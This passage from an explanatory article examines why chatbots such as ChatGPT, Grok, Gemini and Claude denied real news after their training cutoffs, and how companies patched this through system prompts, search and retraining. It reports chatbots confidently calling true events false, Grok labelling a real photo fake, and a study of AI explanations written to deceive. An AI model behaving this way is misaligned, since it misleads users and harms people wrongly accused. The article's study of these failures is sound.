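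ChatGPT later answered correctly about Maduro, and Gemini 3 reversed its answer once Karpathy turned on search. Both corrections support the Tow Center's view, since they would not have come so easily if the architecture could not handle new facts.

Marcus has a stronger case where a model had the facts and still got them wrong, as with Grok's "meme" reply about Kirk and ChatGPT's story of a papal resignation. Walters and colleagues observed a small version of this failure inside open-weight models. They gave each model an outdated answer about which club a soccer player belonged to, along with the player's current Wikipedia page. They then asked for the player's club and tracked which one the model favored, layer by layer, as it processed the text. When gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, they favored the current club at first but switched to the outdated one in the final layers.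 The page had influenced the models, but not enough to change their answers. The study tested only player transfers and did not establish what caused the switch.

But the architecture cannot explain why the models behave so differently. All seven models in the news experiment were large language models, yet the share of true news they accepted ranged from 25% to 97%. Most of that range presumably comes from how the companies built and trained them, which neither Marcus nor the Tow Center discusses. The architecture guarantees that a model's knowledge will go out of date, but how the model responds to a claim it cannot confirm depends heavily on its training and instructions.

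Marcus also expects companies to keep fixing such errors one by one, endlessly. The references experiment suggests they may not have to, because a single reminder about the cutoff changed GPT-5.1's verdicts on hundreds of papers. The reminder worked much less well on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the recent real papers that model judged, it called 59.5% fabricated without the reminder and 47.0% with it.

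## How did the companies fix them?

The companies rarely explained their fixes. Kaplan wrote that Meta had updated Meta AI's responses about the Trump shooting, and Google announced that its AI Overviews had the year right again, but neither company said what it had changed. The table sorts possible fixes by the part of the product they act on. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Fix | How it works | Speed | What it misses | Example |
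|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the topic | The assistant declines all questions about a subject | Hours | Users get no answer, and some questions slip through | Meta AI and the Trump shooting |
| Correct one answer | The company changes or removes the reply to a particular question | Hours to days | Every other question | Bing's AI summaries after NPR's test |
| Add a fact to the system prompt | The model receives the fact before every conversation | Hours, once someone decides to do it | Events nobody thought to add | Claude and the 2024 election |
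| Add a general instruction | The prompt includes a rule for all news after the cutoff | Hours, once someone has written the rule | Replies in which the model ignores the rule | Claude and Pope Leo |
| Search sooner | The model looks things up before it answers | Days for a new instruction, months for retraining | Bad searches and pages the model doesn't open | Claude Opus 4.7's reported prompt |
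| Change the router | Software sends more questions to search or to a better model | Days to weeks | Questions that don't look like news | No confirmed case |
| Train on newer data | The event is in the next model's training text | Months | Everything after the new cutoff | GPT-5.2 and Pope Leo |

A block is quick because nobody has to find out why the model was wrong, but it is easy to leave in place too long, as Meta did. Perplexity went further and took its bot off X, which stopped the false replies there.

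Correcting one answer doesn't prevent errors in others. Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the questions NPR had sent to Microsoft, but this doesn't help people who ask about a different false story. Google corrected the year in AI Overviews within days, but TechRadar still got some wrong answers afterward.

### The election lines in Claude's prompt

The other fixes are easiest to study at Anthropic, which publishes dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes a November 9, 2026 version that still has a short passage about the 2024 presidential election. It states that "Donald Trump won the presidency over Kamala Harris," that he is the current president and that he was inaugurated on January 20, 2025. Claude is supposed to mention this only when it is relevant.

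Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, so its training data should cover the election. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) suggests that Anthropic still had to state the 2024 result forcefully for an earlier model, because Trump had spent years falsely claiming to have won the 2020 election and models had become very good at contradicting that claim. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) says more firmly that without the lines, Claude would deny that Trump was president. Neither post describes a test. Willison's explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that most of the training text described Joe Biden as president, as in Meta AI's case.

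Willison also noticed that the lines were gone from the prompt for Opus 4.7, and attributed this to the model's newer knowledge. Anthropic's archive suggests that this is not the whole reason.

| Model | Date of prompt | Reliable knowledge ends | Election lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | End of January 2025 | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | January 18, 2026 | End of May 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | End of May 2025 | Yes |
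| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | End of January 2026 | No |
| Haiku 4.5 | November 9, 2026 | End of January 2025 | Yes |

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have the same cutoff, but only Opus 4.6's prompt had the lines. No reason is recorded in the archive. Perhaps Opus 4.6 made the mistake in testing and Opus 4.5 did not, or perhaps someone copied the lines from an older prompt.

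A fact in a prompt can also go out of date. The passage calls Trump the current president with no end date, so Anthropic will have to remember to change it if people are still using Haiku 4.5 after the next inauguration. Product details go out of date much sooner. On October 23, 2026, Haiku's prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the company's most recent models, and by November 9 Anthropic had to replace it with Fable 5.2.

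### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A longer notice in the same prompt is about Anthropic itself. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. In response, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

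Willison (2026) logged the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting once a minute. Fable 5 replied normally just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time. A minute later, the script got an error message that Fable 5 was not available, with the instruction "Please use Opus 4.8."

*Fables return and fallout* reports that on June 26 the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to selected government organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiations had led to "significant progress." The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

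Anthropic had finished training Opus 4.8 before any of this happened. If a customer followed the error message and asked Opus 4.8 what had become of Fable 5, the model had no record of the suspension unless it could search the web.

By August 9, Anthropic had added a notice to the prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose reliable knowledge ends with May 2026. The notice gives the dates of the release, the suspension, the lifting of the controls and the return, and links to the company's statement. It also states that Claude knows about these events only from the notice. If someone asks, Claude should confirm them "accurately and matter-of-factly," without denying the suspension or giving opinions about the controls, and should check for newer information when it can search.

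A company can change a system prompt in minutes, but it has to decide to do so for each model. Haiku 4.5 had the same notice by October 7, but may have lacked it for much of the summer. On September 2, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) described the Haiku page as containing the original prompt of October 2025 and an update of January 2026. If there was no later version by then, Haiku lacked the notice for more than eleven weeks after the suspension began. The description may be incomplete, because it leaves out a revision that Willison (2025) had dated to November 19, 2025.

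The notice may have been a correction or a precaution. Willison once remarked that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before its makers told it not to, so the words "doesn't deny the suspension happened" would suggest that Claude had denied it. But published reports of a denial are not easy to find, and Anthropic's general rule could explain the notice without one. Under that rule, Claude should avoid both confirming and denying events after its cutoff. Without the notice, a user who asked whether Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 would have received a noncommittal answer about the company's own conduct, which could easily have looked like evasion. Willison (2026) described the notice as a way of making sure that Claude doesn't answer incorrectly, which fits either explanation.

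### A rule for all later news

Because nobody can write a notice for every event, Anthropic has also given Claude general instructions about news from after its cutoff, and has changed them repeatedly.

| Date | Model | Instruction on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| July 12, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | Answer as a well-informed person from April 2024 would |
| September 9, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 | Never claim that such events are "unverified or rumors"; just state the cutoff |
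| October 22, 2024 | Haiku 3.5 | Never imply that they are inaccurate or only "allegedly happened" |
| August 5, 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Neither agree with nor deny claims about them |
| September 29, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Search the web, especially for deaths, elections and appointments |
| October 15, 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | Neither agree nor deny; suggest turning on web search |
| February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Avoid agreeing or denying; state clearly that the answer may be outdated |

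The September 2024 line is close to a ban on accusations of fabrication. Anthropic did not explain why it added the line that summer. Sonnet 3.5's training data ended in April 2024, before the attempt on Trump's life and Biden's withdrawal from the race, so its users had a lot of surprising news to ask about.

The first wording referred to "purported events," which cast doubt on them, and told Claude to "just" inform the user about its cutoff, which must have made conversations tedious. Sonnet 3.5's next prompt dropped the word "purported" and allowed Claude to discuss an event as the user presented it, without repeating the cutoff date. It also explicitly told Claude not to deny the truth of events after the cutoff.

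The current wording is softer than the 2025 wording. In Haiku 4.5's original prompt, Claude "can't know either way" about later events and "neither agrees with nor denies" claims about them. By November 2026, this had become "often can't know" and "avoids agreeing with or denying", with the explanation that Claude cannot verify such claims when the search tool is off. That explanation also makes clear that Claude need not stay neutral if it has searched and found the answer, or if the prompt supplies it.

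Other instructions can conflict with this rule. Opus 4.1's prompt included the rule against denying later events, but it also told Claude to check messages for false presuppositions and to point out problems such as a "lack of evidence" when someone presented an "unverifiable" claim. A model without a search tool can't verify this morning's news, so a reply that followed the second instruction could sound much like ChatGPT's denials of Maduro's capture. The prompt didn't specify which instruction took precedence.

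### Was the rule in force when Claude denied Pope Leo?

In a test by the National Catholic Register on October 31, 2025, Claude denied that Pope Leo XIV existed. It is unclear which Claude model the reporter used, because the Register gave the model's cutoff as January 2025, and Anthropic listed that date in its prompts for all three of its newest models.

Two of the three models, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5, were under the rule to neither agree with nor deny claims about events after January 2025, so a flat denial from either one broke it.

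Sonnet 4.5 had no such rule that month. Its prompt instructed Claude to search without asking for permission, because it could not know what had happened after the cutoff, and to be "especially careful" to search when asked about deaths, elections, appointments or major incidents. The change of pope involved both a death and an election. The prompt also warned against overconfident claims based on a lack of search results. A denial would have gone against these instructions too, although a model can't search if the user has turned search off.

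So if the reporter used Claude's ordinary app with any of these models, the denial went against the published prompt. If the model was Sonnet 4.5, its training data may even have included reports of Leo's election. Anthropic calls its knowledge reliable only to January 2025, but some of its training data runs to July 2025. Willison had noticed a similar gap in Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, whose training data ran to March 2025. He guessed that Anthropic gave the models the earlier date to keep them from relying on patchy information about the last months. The earlier date could also lead a model to set aside true information from those months.

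One denial doesn't show the rule was useless, since nobody counted how many denials it prevented. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is better evidence because it compared models, and a reminder about the cutoff helped GPT-5.1 much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company therefore has to test its instructions on each new model.

### Searching sooner

A rule about unconfirmed news matters less if the model looks the news up. Anthropic's instructions on when to search seem to have changed greatly between 2025 and 2026, though some of the evidence is leaked text.

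Willison examined a leaked copy of Claude 4's search instructions. The instructions told Claude to search immediately for time-sensitive topics, but only when the information was beyond its cutoff, changing quickly or needed in real time. If Claude was unsure whether to search, it should "answer directly but offer to search." That is a poor policy for breaking news, because the user gets the wrong answer first and has to decide whether to doubt it.

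*Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an annotated copy of a leaked prompt dated April 17, has a section called "search_first" that reverses the policy. Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, instead of answering and then offering to check. Under this section, Claude's "confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." The example given is the leader of a country, which may feel known but can change.

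The leaked section is probably genuine, but Anthropic is not known to have confirmed it. The prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 on April 16 does not include the section. However, Anthropic now explains that for current models it publishes a single version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, where an instruction to search would make no sense. The published prompt does tell Claude to use a tool to find missing information before asking the user for it, which fits the leaked instruction to search.

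It is also hard to know how much the instruction helped, because Search Engine World's July 2026 test did not compare Claude with and without it. Claude gave no outdated answers in that test, as one would expect if it searched before every such question. For OpenAI's models, Amani and colleagues found that such instructions mattered less than which model was used.

A model could follow the instruction perfectly and still miss requests that aren't factual questions, such as Abe Gurko's for help with an article or the Irish Times columnist's for a picture of the pope. The instruction would also have to cover facts that a reply relies on but the user didn't ask for.

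A router could send some of these requests to search before the model writes anything, but no company seems to have publicly credited a router change with fixing a denial. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT assigned free users to models in December 2025, three weeks before ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, but Gizmodo reported that the aim was to save money. If Perplexity's "likely fraud" explanation is right, the fix would be to stop penalizing such questions, or at least to tell users when an answer comes from old data.

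### What other companies have published

Both Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts for their chatbots by April 2026, although Willison wrote that month that Anthropic was the only major AI company to do so. xAI's prompt for Grok on X included the words "extremely skeptical," which pushed the model toward doubt, while Anthropic had told Claude not to treat later news as rumor.

Google's prompts are known mainly from fragments, such as the date mentioned in Gemini's displayed reasoning in February 2026. A date can indicate to a model that time has passed, but it doesn't specify how to treat reports from the intervening months.

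The best public evidence about OpenAI's approach is the extracted search instructions that Amani and colleagues tested. If the copies were accurate, the instructions for GPT-5.3-chat discouraged searching more strongly than those for the older o4-mini, while Anthropic's apparently changed in the opposite direction. The researchers counted searches and did not look for rules about denying recent events, so OpenAI may well have such a rule.

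Anthropic's record is also incomplete. Willison found that the published prompts leave out both the descriptions of Claude's tools and the search guidelines that Claude had mentioned. Claude's account is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it uses other versions of the prompt when search is on.

### Users whom a prompt fix does not reach

Anthropic's prompt fixes reach only people who use its own apps. Developers who use the API write their own prompt or send none. Willison showed the difference in 2025 by asking Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was. It replied only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. The app's prompt would have given it the full name.

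The export-control notice has the same limit. Willison's script was using the API when Fable 5 shut down, and the error message directed it to Opus 4.8. Someone using Opus 4.8 through the API would not have received a notice about the suspension, even if Anthropic had added one to the app's prompt that evening.

Developers can copy Anthropic's rule about later news into their own prompts, but only if they know they need it. Many write prompts for a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about train tickets, and may not expect users to bring up news about the pope. They also have to turn on the search tool separately. This may help explain why the most recent denials recorded by a named tester, Full Fact, came from models used through the API.

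Open-weight models are even harder to repair. OpenAI can release a better version of gpt-oss-20b, but it cannot update the copies already on people's computers, which may go on naming Biden as the winner of the 2024 election. Most company-side fixes, such as a block, a corrected answer or a new router, don't help either, because they change software that the downloaded model doesn't use. People who run these copies can add a prompt with the current date and the model's cutoff, or connect a search tool.

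### How long newer training data takes

Newer training data does reach API users and people who download open-weight models, but only if they switch to the new model, and it is slow to arrive. GPT-5.2 came out 217 days after Pope Leo's election. Anthropic's first model with reliable knowledge of that period was Opus 4.5, whose prompt is dated November 24, 2025, 200 days after the election. Opus 4.7 came out 103 days after the raid on Caracas, but its reliable knowledge ends in the month of the raid, so its training data may contain fairly little about the aftermath.

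Older models also remain in use. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* explains that the model remains available for people who prefer it or want to continue work they started with it. Haiku 4.5 was still getting prompt updates in November 2026, more than 21 months after its reliable knowledge ended. The updated prompts also warn Claude that users can switch models mid-conversation, so an earlier message that gives a different cutoff date may be accurate.

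Training data can also end partway through a series of events. Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge runs through the end of June 2026, so it could include the suspension of Fable 5 on June 12 but not its return on July 1. Without a search or a notice in its prompt, Fable 5.1 might tell a user that Fable 5 was still unavailable. Haiku 4.5 could not have made this error from its training data, which is much older and predates the suspension.

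## What should a chatbot say about news it cannot confirm?

*Wired* called the false answers about Maduro "expected behavior," and the Tow Center's researchers replied in CJR that they were "a product defect." Both descriptions can be true. A phone maker expects a few phones in every thousand to leave the factory with a dead battery, and those phones are still defective. The two sides disagree about whether users or companies should have to guard against the error.

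*Wired*'s warning to users is useful because no company can guarantee a search every time one is needed, and searching has drawbacks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A search tool raised the models' average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions they recognized from 54.7% to 47.7% and doubled the computation needed for each correct response. OpenAI's original promise that ChatGPT "will choose to search" also allowed for missed searches, and its *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* uses the weaker wording "may choose to search."

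The Tow Center's best argument is that the question about Maduro clearly had an answer, which was leading the news. Xie and colleagues found that search helps with answerable questions. Barrett also couldn't tell from the reply that ChatGPT might not have searched. Expecting an error doesn't excuse the company that sells the product, either. Marcus thinks nobody should be surprised by such answers, but he still blames the companies.

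The Tow Center is right about chatbots sold with live search. "Expected behavior" is a fairer description of a downloaded model with no search tool, but even then, users should expect it to say it doesn't know whether the news is true rather than call it false.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether foreign troops have captured a certain president. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance that the president has been captured since the chatbot's cutoff is 1%, so the odds are 1 to 99. People ask the question 50 times as often if the capture is real, so being asked multiplies the odds by 50. The chatbot then searches and finds a set of news reports that is 1,000 times as likely to exist if the capture is real, which multiplies the odds by another 1,000.

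| What the chatbot has to go on | Odds that the capture is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only how rare such captures are | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The fact that someone is asking | (1 × 50) to 99 = 50 to 99 | 34% |
| The question and the news reports | (50 × 1,000) to 99 ≈ 505 to 1 | 99.8% |

The middle row applies to a chatbot that hasn't searched. It has good reason to doubt the capture, since the odds are still about two to one against it. But if it flatly denied the event every time in this position, it would be wrong about one time in three.

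The factor of 50 may be too high, because hoaxes also make people ask questions. With a factor of 5, the probability before the search is only 4.8%, and "probably not" would be a fair answer. The same news reports would still raise it to 98%. Searching matters much more than the starting assumptions, so a chatbot that can search should do that instead of arguing.

Staying neutral can also be a mistake. Anthropic's rule that Claude should avoid confirming or denying later events suits the middle row, but a chatbot that still says it "can't confirm" the capture at 99.8% is withholding an answer it has.

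### Real event, fake picture

Some of the evidence circulating on the day of the raid was fake. PolitiFact traced an image of Maduro held by soldiers in fatigues, one with the letters DEA on his uniform. The conservative activist Benny Johnson posted it on Facebook that day, and users shared the post 14,000 times. Two days later, an X user named Ian Weber wrote that he had created the picture with AI. An AI-generated video of Venezuelans celebrating in the streets got 5.3 million views.

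EBU Spotlight reported that all morning there was no official photograph to compare with the forgeries. Its fact-checkers relied partly on SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put into images. One widely shared version looked like a photograph of a television screen, which made detection harder, but a cleaner copy contained the watermark. Full Fact found other copies that Google's search did not flag, possibly because people had cropped, filtered or rephotographed them. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but failing to find it is little evidence that the picture is real.

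The capture was real even though some pictures of it were forged. A chatbot should say separately whether an event happened and whether a particular picture of it is authentic.

Grok misjudged two images of Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the Bondi Beach attack, calling a real one fake and a fake one real. It reportedly called a photo of him covered in blood "staged or fake." According to AAP FactCheck, a misinformation site cited this reply in an article that presented the attack as a false-flag operation. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* reports that Grok called an AI-generated image, which appeared to show someone applying the blood, "consistent with a real photo." Both errors supported the false claim that his injuries were faked. Ostrovsky wrote on X that he saw the images while being prepared for surgery.

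### Ten articles can be one source

News reports can mislead a chatbot even when nobody has forged them, because many are copies. In the example, suppose the factor of 1,000 came from three reports, each 10 times as likely to exist if the capture is real. If three reporters worked independently, the factors multiply to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If two of the reports are reprints of the third, there is only one factor of 10, and the probability is

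(50 × 10) / (50 × 10 + 99) ≈ 83%.

That is still good evidence, but it is far from 99.8%.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when one report supported them, and 90% when three identical reports from different outlets did. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note.

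Not all models have this weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models gave exact repetitions much less weight than they would have by simply adding up the messages. People can make the same error. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when the agreement was only apparent as when it came from independent primary sources.

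A model can also accept false claims while rejecting true ones. After three reprints, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted all the lies about invented people, but only 39% of legitimate updates to facts it had already learned. That combination is bad for news, which is mostly about people and institutions the model has some information about.

Making a model more suspicious of everything would not solve this. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed models on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, then asked them to rate claims about recent events. On claims for which Gemini 2.5 Flash reported no factual basis, the briefing lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale and did not lower its rating of false ones. When the researchers added a reminder that persuasive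 language doesn't make a claim false, ratings of true claims rose and ratings of false ones fell. An AI wrote all the false claims, so the benefit may not carry over to hoaxes written by people.

### What a false denial does to people

No published experiment seems to have shown people a chatbot's denial of breaking news and measured what they believed afterward. The closest is probably DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants ChatGPT's verdict on each. ChatGPT wrongly called four of the 20 true headlines false, and participants who saw those verdicts were 12.75 percentage points less likely to believe the four headlines than participants who saw no verdicts. The figure comes from only four headlines and a model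 that is now very old, but it shows that a chatbot can make people less likely to believe true news.

A wrong verdict may be more persuasive when it comes with a plausible reason. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), AI explanations written to deceive reduced people's belief in true headlines and made their ratings 14 percentage points less accurate than ratings made without feedback. ChatGPT and Perplexity also gave explanations with their false verdicts about Maduro, though they were not instructed to deceive anyone.

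Research using film trivia suggests that people who don't already know the answer are especially vulnerable to a chatbot's errors. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the questions without the AI, but only 3% when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones did not remove the effect.

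Corrections make people less likely to trust an AI that is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for the wrong answer to a series of reasoning questions. It persuaded people 48% of the time when they never learned the correct answers, but those who learned them after each conversation trusted it only 21% of the time. People would quickly find out that a chatbot had wrongly denied a president's capture, because the story would be on every front page, but they might never find out that it had wrongly denied a local official's resignation.

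A user who discovers the error may stop trusting the chatbot. After the argument about Mayor Mamdani, Gurko wrote, in the piece reprinted by In That Howling Infinite, "now I don't trust it. Not completely." Gurko planned to keep using ChatGPT but to check its work with Claude, which is a sensible precaution, though it takes extra time.

A chatbot's false answer can also harm someone who never asked it anything. In 2025, Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza as one taken in Yemen nearly seven years earlier. The French lawmaker Aymeric Caron, who had posted the photograph, was then accused of spreading disinformation, according to Al-Monitor (2025). The German broadcaster DW described a similar case in which users flooded a correct post with Grok's false claim that the post's pictures were from 2016. In both cases Grok misdated photographs rather than denying a news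 event, but these cases are better evidence of public harm than any of the laboratory studies.

### Three honest replies

Admitting uncertainty can also mislead readers. DeVerna and colleagues found that when ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9.12 percentage points. This result rests on only two headlines, so it may not hold up. ChatGPT's wording may have contributed, because its unsure replies often included the phrase "It is possible that," which a reader could take as mild support.

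The drafts in the table answer "Has President Holt resigned?" Holt is the invented president from the earlier example. In the last row, the user asks on Monday evening, before the news is settled.

| Situation | Draft reply |
|---|---|
| Search available | "Yes, on Monday. The president's office has published the resignation letter, and two news agencies confirmed it through separate officials. Here are the links." |
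| Search unavailable | "I can't tell. My training data ends last winter and I can't search the web here, so I would have no record of a resignation this week whether or not it happened. A current news site can settle it." |
| Sources in conflict | "Reports conflict. One news agency says Holt has resigned, citing an unnamed official, and the president's office denies it. Nine other articles repeat the agency's report, so they don't confirm it. I don't know yet which account is right." |

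When a search confirms the news, the honest answer is a plain yes, with links so the user can check the evidence. Words such as "reportedly" would understate that evidence.

Without search, the reply is honest because it claims no knowledge of this week's events and explains why the model's lack of information isn't evidence that an event didn't happen. In April, ChatGPT left out that explanation when it suggested a better answer about Maduro. Its version began, "I'm not aware of that event," which a reader could easily take to mean that the event hadn't happened.

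When sources conflict, the chatbot should attribute each claim to whoever made it and count copies of the same report as one source. It could also say which account seems more likely if it gives a reason.

None of the drafts contains a guess about why the user believes Holt resigned. A chatbot should call something a hoax when it has evidence, such as the watermark in the forged picture of Maduro, and should show the user that evidence.

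A chatbot that can't search can still help with an article the user pastes in, without vouching for it. It could begin, "Going by the article you pasted, which I can't check," and then answer the question. The same approach works for editing. ChatGPT could have edited Gurko's piece as asked and noted that its own information, which might be out of date, still listed Eric Adams as mayor.
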